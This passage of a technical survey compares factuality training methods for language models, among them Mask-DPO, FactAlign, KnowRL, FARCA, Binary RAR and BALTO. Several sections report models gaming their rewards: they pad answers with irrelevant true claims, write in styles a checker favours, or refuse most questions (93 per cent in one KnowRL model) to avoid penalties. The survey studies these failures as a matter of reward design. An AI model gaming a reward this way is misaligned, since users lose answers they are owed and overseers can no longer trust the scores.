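| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Masking added 9.1 points on ANAH-v2, the scorer that also labelled the training data, and 2.1 points on FActScore. Masking accounted for about a third of the total improvement on both scorers, and ordinary DPO accounted for the rest.

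ANAH-v2 and FActScore give very different estimates of how accurate the answers are. ANAH-v2 passes more than three quarters of Mask-DPO's sentences, while FActScore finds support for only a quarter of its claims. Because one false claim makes a whole sentence false, the share of sentences that pass should be lower than the share of claims that are supported. At least one scorer must therefore be unreliable on these questions. FActScore may be the weaker one, since it was designed for biographies.

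On biographies, Mask-DPO raised the FActScore from 30.29 to 39.39 per cent, but partly by saying less. The average number of incorrect facts fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, and the number of correct facts fell by more than a quarter, from 16.83 to 12.16. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, had a similar score of 40.47 per cent with 23.58 correct facts, nearly twice as many as Mask-DPO. FactTune, which ranks whole answers, reached 37.97 per cent with 15.93 correct facts.

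Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed what the model knows, not just how it writes. Their evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, in which ANAH-v2 chose the most accurate of n attempts. With one attempt, the original model scored 47.79 and the trained one 70.67. With 256 attempts, they scored 80.98 and 94.09. Gu and colleagues say the gap would have closed if training had only made good answers more frequent. But the gap did narrow, from 23 points to 13, and shorter answers offer a simpler explanation for the rest, because a model that makes fewer claims is more likely to get them all right.

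Precise credit also doesn't make up for badly chosen training answers. In one experiment, the model could see a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. This should have made the preferred answers better, but the trained model scored 39.43, lower than the untrained model, and wrote 1,347 false sentences in the test instead of 476. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts caused the poor results. Another possibility is that the model learned to include as much detail as it would with the document in front of it.

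### A label for every sentence

*FactAlign* can penalise a false sentence in an otherwise good answer. It builds on KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each text and not a pair to compare. *FactAlign* applies such a label to each sentence, treating the sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the text before it. A sentence counts as good only if the verifier finds support for every claim in it. Apart from constant factors, training maximises

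$$\sigma\big(\beta(d_i - z_0)\big) \text{ for a good sentence, and } \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - d_i)\big) \text{ for a bad one}$$

where $d_i$ is the same log ratio as before and $z_0$ is the policy's average drift from its starting point. Good sentences become more likely relative to that drift, and bad ones less likely.

The full loss also contains an ordinary KTO term for the whole answer. An answer counts as good if its F1@100, which combines factual precision with the number of claims (capped at 100), exceeds 0.75. The sentence term therefore penalizes a false sentence in a good answer while the whole-answer term somewhat encourages it, though the sentence term has twice the weight. The verifier checks individual claims but the update applies to whole sentences, so a true claim is also penalized if it shares a sentence with a false one.

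After one round of training Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the researchers removed the sentence term to measure its effect.

| Training | F1@100 | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 61.74 | 77.41 |
| Whole-answer labels | 73.12 | 73.27 |
| Whole-answer and sentence labels | 77.10 | 78.44 |

With whole-answer labels alone, F1@100 rose while precision fell, so the model must have been making more claims, with a larger share of them wrong. Adding sentence labels brought precision back to slightly above its starting level. After three rounds, the full method had doubled the number of claims per answer, from 66.8 to 135.1, at a precision of 79.59 per cent. The sentence labels seem to have helped mainly by letting the model write more without becoming less accurate. The sentence term also occasionally made training unstable.

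An independent study gives mixed support for the method as a whole. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested the Llama-3-8B model that the *FactAlign* researchers had released. It made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original Llama (12.0 versus 14.7) and slightly more supported ones (32.4 versus 30.5). But when Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2B with the method, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points.

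Amatya and colleagues left out the general human preference data that *FactAlign* mixes with its factuality labels. *FactAlign* also reports no improvement without that mixture, because the model overfitted and repeated itself. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, precision on biographies fell from 35.1 per cent before training to 34.3 per cent after. Amatya and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and ran each method once, so their results don't rule out a gain from full training. They also didn't test the sentence term separately.

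### Checking the reasoning behind an answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they give a short final answer. As in mathematics, a correct answer can follow from faulty steps, so three methods add a factual check on the reasoning. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, describe them as follows:

- KnowRL splits the reasoning into claims and checks them, but combines the verdicts into one factual reward for the whole output.
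- FSPO checks each reasoning step and adjusts that step's advantage.
- FaithRL also works step by step, and discourages steps that the evidence doesn't support.

KnowRL thus checks smaller units than the other two but updates a larger one. Its results are hard to interpret because it also rewards the model for declining to answer, and a model can make fewer mistakes by answering less often. *KnowRL* (2025) reports a 20.3 per cent drop in the rate of incorrect answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, for a 7-billion-parameter model. When Amatya and colleagues gave 500 of these questions to the model that the KnowRL team had released, it refused 93 per cent, up from 10 per cent before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent because that measure counts only the questions the model answers.

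The reward can make refusing the better choice. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns $3p - 1$ on average, which is better than refusing only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Even so, refusals stayed at about 0.2 per cent in a training run by Amatya and colleagues that followed the paper's settings. With a higher learning rate, or without the initial supervised stage, the model ended up refusing almost everything.

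The clearest test of where to apply a reward comes from CorVer, which rewards sentences according to word counts in Wikipedia. CorVer adds a sentence's reward only to that sentence's tokens, whereas in fine-grained RLHF a token's advantage also includes later rewards.

Fan and colleagues compared this with a version that averaged the same sentence rewards into one score for the whole answer. Both versions also rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over five sets of short questions.

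| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and format only | 32.6% |
| With sentence rewards averaged over the answer | 35.5% |
| With each reward on its own sentence | 37.7% |

The sentence rewards added 5.2 points, 2.2 of them from putting the rewards in the right place. Accuracy was higher on all five tests, and the largest difference was 5 points on TruthfulQA. Both versions used the same labels, so a better verifier can't explain the gain. Placement therefore seems to help even when the signal is as crude as a word count. However, the tests scored only the final answers, and a model may get better at answering trivia questions without writing more accurate paragraphs.

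### From a claim to its own words

A sentence can still be too large a unit for assigning credit, since many sentences mix true and false claims. Like RLFH, FARCA assigns the verdict on each claim to the words that state it. It also estimates how reliable each verdict is.

| Method | Unit it checks | Unit it updates with the factual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | Claim | Whole output |
| *FactAlign* | Claim | Sentence and whole answer |
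| Mask-DPO | Sentence | Sentence |
| CorVer | Sentence | Sentence |
| FSPO and FaithRL | Reasoning step | Reasoning step |
| RLFH and FARCA | Claim | The claim's own tokens |

During training, each factual question comes with passages from Wikipedia, which serve as evidence. The policy writes six outputs per question, and Xie and colleagues process each one as follows:

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-4o splits the reasoning into self-contained claims and marks the words that each one comes from. A program corrects common mistakes, such as linking a claim to an earlier mention of the same name. It discards claims that it can't locate, which are fewer than 2 per cent of the total.
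2. **Score each claim.** A small verifier called HHEM returns a number $h$ between 0 and 1 for how well the passages support the claim. FARCA converts it to $r = 2h - 1$, which runs from −1 to +1.
3. **Test the verdict.** The program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. The change in $r$, written $\Delta$, shows how much the verdict depended on that sentence.
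4. **Set a weight.** A larger change gives the verdict more weight:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right)$$

5. **Mix the advantages.** The output as a whole gets an ordinary GRPO advantage, $A$, based on its format, its final answer and its weighted average factual score. Each claim then gets

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Tokens that belong to several claims receive the average of those claims' advantages. Tokens that belong to none, such as connecting phrases, keep $A$.

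Some verifiers judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, and the test in step 3 addresses this weakness. If the verdict stays the same after the best evidence is removed, the verifier may not have been using that evidence. Xie and colleagues checked this idea by comparing three verifiers' verdicts with human labels on reasoning for 100 questions. All three were more accurate when $\Delta$ was larger.

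Zhang's causal definition of credit uses a different test, comparing what the model wrote with an alternative from the same point to see how the final reward would change. FARCA changes the evidence instead of the text, so its weight indicates how reliable a verdict is, not how much the claim contributed to the final answer.

#### One sentence, two directions

Suppose a question asks where the winner of two particular Nobel Prizes was born. The policy correctly answers Warsaw, and its output has an advantage of +1.2. But its reasoning contains the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and in medicine in 1911." GPT-4o splits this into two claims, one for each prize.

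Suppose the verifier returns 0.95 for the physics prize claim with all the evidence and 0.30 without the most relevant sentence. Then $r$ falls from 0.9 to −0.4, so $\Delta$ is 1.3 and the weight is almost 1. The claim's advantage is close to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

For the medicine prize, suppose the score is 0.10 with the evidence and 0.30 after the program removes the sentence about chemistry. Then $r$ is −0.8 and rises to −0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and the weight is 0.77. The claim's advantage is

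$$0.23 \times 1.2 + 0.77 \times (-0.8) \times 1.2 = -0.46$$

The sign has flipped, so training makes these words less likely even though the output as a whole did well.

| Words | Ordinary GRPO | Credit spread over the sentence | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize" | +1.20 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| "in physics in 1903" | +1.20 | +0.31 | +1.08 |
| "and in medicine in 1911" | +1.20 | +0.31 | −0.46 |

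The opening words belong to both claims, so they get the average of the two claims' credit. If FARCA spread the credit over the whole sentence, every word would get that average, and the false claim would become more likely. FARCA still penalizes the correct year along with the wrong field, because they belong to the same claim. Splitting that claim into one about the year and one about the field would reduce the penalty on "1911".

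The same mechanism can give a true claim a positive advantage even when the output as a whole has a negative one. If the policy had given the wrong birthplace and the output's advantage were −1.2, the claim about physics would still have an advantage of about +1.07.

The result changes when the verdict is less trusted. Suppose removing the chemistry sentence raises the score for the medicine prize only from 0.10 to 0.12. Then $\Delta$ is 0.04, the weight is 0.35, and the claim's advantage is +0.43. Training would reinforce the false claim, though much less than ordinary GRPO would.

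Under these formulas, a correction can flip a sign only if $w$ exceeds one half, which requires $\Delta$ to exceed 0.16. During training, 36 per cent of claims met that condition, and about 11 per cent of the marked spans changed sign. When removing the evidence makes no difference to a verdict, $w$ falls to its minimum of 0.31, so the verdict still has nearly a third of full weight.

The evidence test may also work better for true claims than for false ones. Removing the key sentence usually leaves a true claim without support, so its score drops sharply. A false claim may score low with or without that sentence, because a verifier can give similar scores to contradicted and unmentioned claims. A fabricated claim that no passage mentions has no key evidence to remove. FARCA would then give low weight to some of the verdicts that matter most.

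### How much FARCA adds

Xie and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,523 mathematics problems. They then gave the models four tests of hallucination. The table shows the average scores, calculated from the published results. The GRPO row shows the scores of models trained on the same questions but rewarded only for the format and the final answer.

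| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 13.45 |
| GRPO | 23.21 | 18.03 |
| KnowRL | 22.66 | 17.95 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 |
| FaithRL | 23.61 | 18.36 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 |

FARCA had the highest score on every test for both models, but its lead over ordinary GRPO was only 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. With FARCA, Qwen's F1 on SimpleQA was only 3.56 per cent, so it still failed on nearly all of those questions.

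With Qwen, KnowRL did worse than ordinary GRPO on three of the four tests, and FSPO did worse than GRPO on all four. Xie and colleagues suggest that coarse factual rewards caused this by giving true and false statements the same credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because FSPO assigns credit more finely than KnowRL and still did worse than GRPO.

The ranking also depends on who runs the experiment. When Fan and colleagues trained the same Llama model, FSPO averaged 33.5 per cent on their five tests, compared with 32.6 for GRPO without factual rewards and 24.8 for KnowRL. Their tests gave no credit for refusals, which KnowRL encourages. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself, with different training questions, so these comparisons are weak evidence about granularity.

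FARCA's ablations are more informative, since they change one part at a time. Xie and colleagues ran them on Qwen:

| Version | Average on the four hallucination tests |
|---|---|
| Full FARCA | 25.36 |
| Credit spread over the sentence | 24.40 |
| Every verdict given full weight | 24.43 |
| Verdicts reduced to true, false or neutral | 24.89 |

Moving from sentences to claims added about 1 point, and so did weighting the verdicts by reliability. On TruthfulQA, the difference between claim-level and sentence-level credit was 0.9 points, or about 7 questions if the researchers used the full set of 817. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. It is also less than half of the 2.2 points that Fan and colleagues gained by moving from whole answers to sentences, though the two experiments used different models, rewards and tests.

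The mathematics results need even more caution. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, FARCA solved three (10.00 per cent) and GRPO solved one (3.33 per cent). The gains on larger sets, such as 63.2 per cent against 53.2 on MATH-500, are harder to dismiss, but they are difficult to explain because the mathematics problems received ordinary GRPO training in both cases. None of the three ablations brought the MATH-500 score below 61. Something other than the placement of factual credit probably separates the FARCA runs from the GRPO baseline, and it may also account for part of the difference on the hallucination tests.

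## Can one verdict on the whole answer do as well?

In the CorVer and FARCA experiments, placing a factual reward more precisely raised average scores by one or two points. That is a small gain for the work of extracting claims, checking each one and tracing it back to its words. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single reward for the whole answer, without any of these steps. The reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Hannaneh Hajishirzi was a senior author of both this paper and the 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues.

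### How the check works

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, a program uses each recorded reply as a Google query and saves up to 10 of the pages it finds. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the saved pages. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then reads the passages, the prompt and the answer together and returns a verdict.

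The atmosphere answer would score 0 if a passage said that argon was the third most common gas. But the checker only looks for contradictions, so if the answer also named an imaginary scientist who first measured argon, and no passage mentioned the subject, the invention would pass. The paper's abstract describes passing answers as entirely correct, but a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that.

### The case for a cruder reward

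The main argument for Binary RAR is that a policy can exploit partial credit. An answer with four true claims and one false one has a factual precision of 80 per cent. Adding five obvious truths raises that to 90 per cent without correcting the error. Under Binary RAR both versions score 0, so the padding gains nothing. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced Meta's graded method, 36 per cent of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. Binary RAR can still reward vagueness, though, because a vague answer is less likely to contradict anything.

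Claim-level scores are also noisy. A program has to extract each claim, find evidence and judge the claim, and it can go wrong at any step. GRPO can magnify the noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers score between 0.80 and 0.83 only because the program split some sentences differently, the update treats those gaps like real differences in accuracy. Such gaps don't affect a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer, but an answer loses all its reward if even one claim is wrongly flagged as false.

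The last argument for a single verdict is speed, since checking the whole answer in one pass made training 2 to 4 times faster than splitting it into claims, depending on the answer's length. This saving comes from the single pass, not the binary score. The checker's instructions already require it to name the contradiction, such as a wrong year, whenever it gives a 0. Binary RAR discards that explanation, but a fine-grained method could use it to place the penalty.

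### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models with Binary RAR and compared the method with DPO and reinforcement learning on VeriScore, the graded claim-by-claim measure. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The long-form column shows the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other topics. The short-question column shows the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates an answer above a reference answer, corrected for length.

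| Training | Long-form hallucination | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a larger drop, from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent, but those figures cover only biographies. Biographies also account for nearly all of Binary RAR's long-form lead over the graded reward. On biographies, the rate was 45.8 per cent with Binary RAR and 51.7 with the graded reward, while on WildHallucinations the rates were 29.2 and 29.5. The lead was clearer with the 4-billion-parameter model, where Binary RAR averaged 37.7 per cent and the graded reward 46.9.

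The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

The rewards differ most in their effect on general quality. AlpacaEval fell by 1.4 per cent with Binary RAR and by 22.8 per cent with the graded reward. But the description of the graded reward doesn't include a relevance term, and without one Meta's own model also won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. The choice of checkpoint may matter too. Chen and colleagues had a rule to stop a run if any general test fell by more than 10 per cent, and the graded model they report was well past that limit.

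### A comparison between two single numbers

Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward each give the whole answer one number, so GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. The experiment therefore compares binary with graded scores and doesn't test sentence-level rewards.

Even as a comparison of scores, it changed several things at once, including the search for evidence and the standard of contradiction instead of support. Chen and colleagues tried three variants to separate these:

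- **VeriScore with a pass mark of one half.** General quality still fell. A policy can reach this mark by adding true claims, so a binary score alone doesn't prevent padding.
- **The share of claims that nothing contradicts.** The model wrote true but less relevant statements.
- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker.** The model learned to write in styles that the checker tended to favour.

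The last variant is the cleanest test because it uses the same checker and changes only the scoring scale. Its result supports the claim that partial credit encourages reward gaming.

Later experiments found a much smaller difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 only if a checker found support for every claim, and compared this with rewarding the share of supported claims. The graded reward made individual claims marginally more accurate, and its advantage was limited when they counted only answers without any error.

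In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with both Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance. The table gives average F1 scores over five sets of long-form questions. F1 combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target.

| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
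| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Each reward scores higher on two models, by less than a point. More surprisingly, neither reward much improves the two smaller Qwen models, which improved so much in the original study. The choice of measure can't easily explain this. If a model removes three quarters of its false claims and keeps its true ones, its F1 should rise sharply, yet Qwen3-8B's score on biographies rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. Luo and colleagues used different training prompts, and they included both rewards as baselines for their own method, so they may have had less reason to tune those rewards.

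Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five other factuality methods, including Meta's graded reward, but didn't test Binary RAR. With two exceptions on long-form questions, they found no significant improvement over the original model. They trained with Meta's method for only a tenth of the published amount.

### When every answer fails

An all-or-nothing reward works less well for long answers, which are more likely to contain at least one error. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with the same independent chance of being right. The table shows how many answers would be free of errors, and how often a group of eight would contain both passes and failures. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

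| Chance that each claim is right | Answers that pass | Groups with a usable signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

At a claim accuracy of 0.7, a typical answer has 14 true claims and 6 false ones. A claim-level reward would give the policy 20 separate pieces of information, while the binary reward would almost always return eight zeros.

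Training on Qwen3 worked better than this calculation would suggest, for several reasons. Errors cluster, so some answers have many and others none. Binary RAR passes false claims that its documents don't mention. Answers also vary in length, and short ones pass more often. If each claim has a 0.7 chance of passing, an answer with 3 claims passes 34 per cent of the time. As a result, many of the answers the policy learns from are short. Chen and colleagues did not build DPO pairs from the verdicts, because so many prompts gave only zeros or only ones that it would have been inefficient.

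### Shorter answers and refusals

The drift penalty does much of the work in Binary RAR. The best policy for the penalised objective, the formula from which DPO starts, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a binary reward, the exponential is the same for every answer that passes. If the original model was twice as likely to write a detailed correct answer as a brief one, the ideal policy keeps that ratio. A graded reward would shift probability towards whichever answer scored higher, perhaps because of its style. This helps explain how a binary reward could leave the quality of the writing unchanged.

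The formula doesn't stop answers from getting shorter, however. Suppose the original model writes a 5-claim answer half the time and a 20-claim answer the other half, and each claim is right with probability 0.9. The short answers pass 59 per cent of the time and the long ones 12 per cent. If we keep only the answers that pass, 83 per cent of them are short, even though length isn't part of the reward.

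In one test, Chen and colleagues found that with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with the larger model used 0.001, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

Refusing is an even safer way to pass, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns 1, the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of all questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20 to 18 per cent. When the researchers told the model to guess, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

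That is a good trade if the user has asked for caution, and the prompt in this test did include an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. Wang and colleagues found that whether a model says this can depend on such an instruction. They trained a model with the instruction in half of the prompts, and it recognised none of the unanswerable questions when tested without it.

Their long-form results also show that a strict reward can remove more true claims than false ones. In this version, they used no drift penalty, treated unsupported claims as failures, and had the model summarise its reasoning for the checker. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published accuracies.

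| Test | All claims, before and after | Supported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the shorter answers contained more supported facts. On the other two tests, the model was already fairly accurate, and supported claims made up about three quarters of the net reduction in claims. Binary RAR's finding that correct claims survive also came from biographies, so it may not hold for subjects a model knows well. The researchers checked answers by hand and found that models trained this way declined to answer about 30 per cent of the biography questions.

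Two rewards were meant to restore detail. Rewarding answers that a language model judged more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

### Rubrics for what an answer should cover

Some of the same researchers later tried to reward the right details rather than more details. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each question a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer should cover. Two language models each draft a list independently, and a third merges the drafts and marks each point as required or optional. For the atmosphere question, the required points might be nitrogen, oxygen and argon, with water vapour as an optional one.

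The coverage score $C$ runs from 0 to 1. Required points contribute up to 0.8, and optional points count only when the answer has covered all the required ones. The atmosphere answer covers two of three required points, so it scores 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. The full reward is

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

where $G$ is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and $P$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The table compares this with its parts, on Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

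| Reward | Qwen: answers without errors | Qwen: coverage | Llama: answers without errors | Llama: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| $G$ only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| $C$ only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| All three | 27.3% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 46.1% |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of answers without errors, but the answers left out more of what the questions asked for. In early runs with the Llama model, answers got shorter so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The reward for $G$ alone lowered Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2 per cent.

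The loss of coverage on Qwen is less certain than it looks, because much of it comes from one test, writing biographies without documents. On that test, Qwen's coverage fell from 39 per cent to less than 5 under every reward, even the one for coverage alone. With that test excluded, the strict reward lowered Qwen's coverage only from 48 to 43 per cent, but it still lowered the Llama model's from 47 to 29 per cent.

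When every answer in a group fails, a rubric can still separate the better answers from the worse ones by their coverage. But a single error still lowers the combined reward sharply. An answer that covers every point and wins the comparison but contains one false sentence scores 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. An evasive answer that covers nothing and loses the comparison also scores 0.5, if it is long enough to avoid the penalty.

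### Leaving out only the doubtful parts

A model that refuses a whole question because of one doubtful detail also withholds the parts it could have answered correctly. When Luo and colleagues trained models to abstain, Qwen3-8B's average F1 fell from 65.63 to 30.24. Their alternative, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to assess each step of its reasoning and base its answer on the steps it rates as reliable.

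To make the training data, VeriScore measures the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and a program labels the step "reliable" if the share reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on reliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.79 to 79.80 per cent, and 96 per cent of the new answers contained only what the original reasoning and answer supported. The model learns by imitation to write the reasoning, the labels and the shortened answer.

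The best threshold, like CURE's penalty for each claim, depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with how useful a true one is. CURE also keeps the two skills separate in training. Liu and Wang apply the factual reward only to the tokens that state claims, so that it doesn't distort the model's confidence estimates.

Luo and colleagues found that training models to imitate these examples gave scores 3.3 to 3.9 points higher than reinforcement learning with the better of the two rewards, for all four models in the table above. The labels influence the answers, which grew longer when the researchers switched some labels from unreliable to reliable and shorter when they did the opposite. Removing the labels from training lowered Qwen3-14B's score on biographies from 54.70 to 48.12.

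This suggests that judging an answer in parts is useful even without a reward for each part. But the comparison between kinds of feedback isn't fair, because GPT-5 wrote the target answers and the reinforcement learning methods had no such help. GPT-5 also ran the checker in the final evaluation, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own edits.

### Whole-answer and token rewards on the same models

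Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test placement more directly in *BALTO*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to answer from supplied documents, and first measured where the errors were. In Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, only 2.77 per cent of tokens were wrong on average, yet 94.7 per cent of groups of eight answers had at least one answer with an error. Penalising the whole answer would therefore mostly penalise correct tokens.

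BALTO checks each claim against the document and, if a claim is false, looks for the smallest part that makes it false. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the wrong part might be only the percentage. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, each token in a supported claim gets the same positive advantage, and all other tokens get 0. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 3/60 = +0.05, so the advantages sum to zero.

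This balance is meant to prevent both the very short answers and the padding that other factual rewards can encourage. BALTO gives an answer without errors no factual advantage, so the model gains nothing by padding it.

Li and colleagues also prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than those of a whole-answer reward when

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T$$

where $N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens and $T$ is the answer's length. The proof simplifies how tokens affect one another. At the measured error rate of 2.77 per cent, the condition holds only for answers of up to about 325 tokens, and for even fewer if the number of errors varies. Longer answers may still benefit, but the proof doesn't cover them.

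In the experiments, BALTO produced the answers most faithful to the documents on all three sets of questions with both models. On average, it beat the best competing training method in each case by 3.1 percentage points, and its largest lead was 6.7 points. The competitors included whole-answer and token-level methods, so its average lead over the whole-answer methods must be at least 3.1 points. It also led by 2.7 points on a score that combines faithfulness with informativeness.

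These results favour precise placement, but they come from tasks where both the model and the checker are given the evidence. In Binary RAR's tests, models answered from memory, which makes errors more common and harder to verify. BALTO also combines precise placement with its balancing rule, so we can't attribute its lead to placement alone. Binary RAR's checker already identifies each contradiction, so it would allow a cleaner test. One copy of a model could be trained with the verdict applied to the whole answer, and another with the same verdict applied only to the words that caused it.
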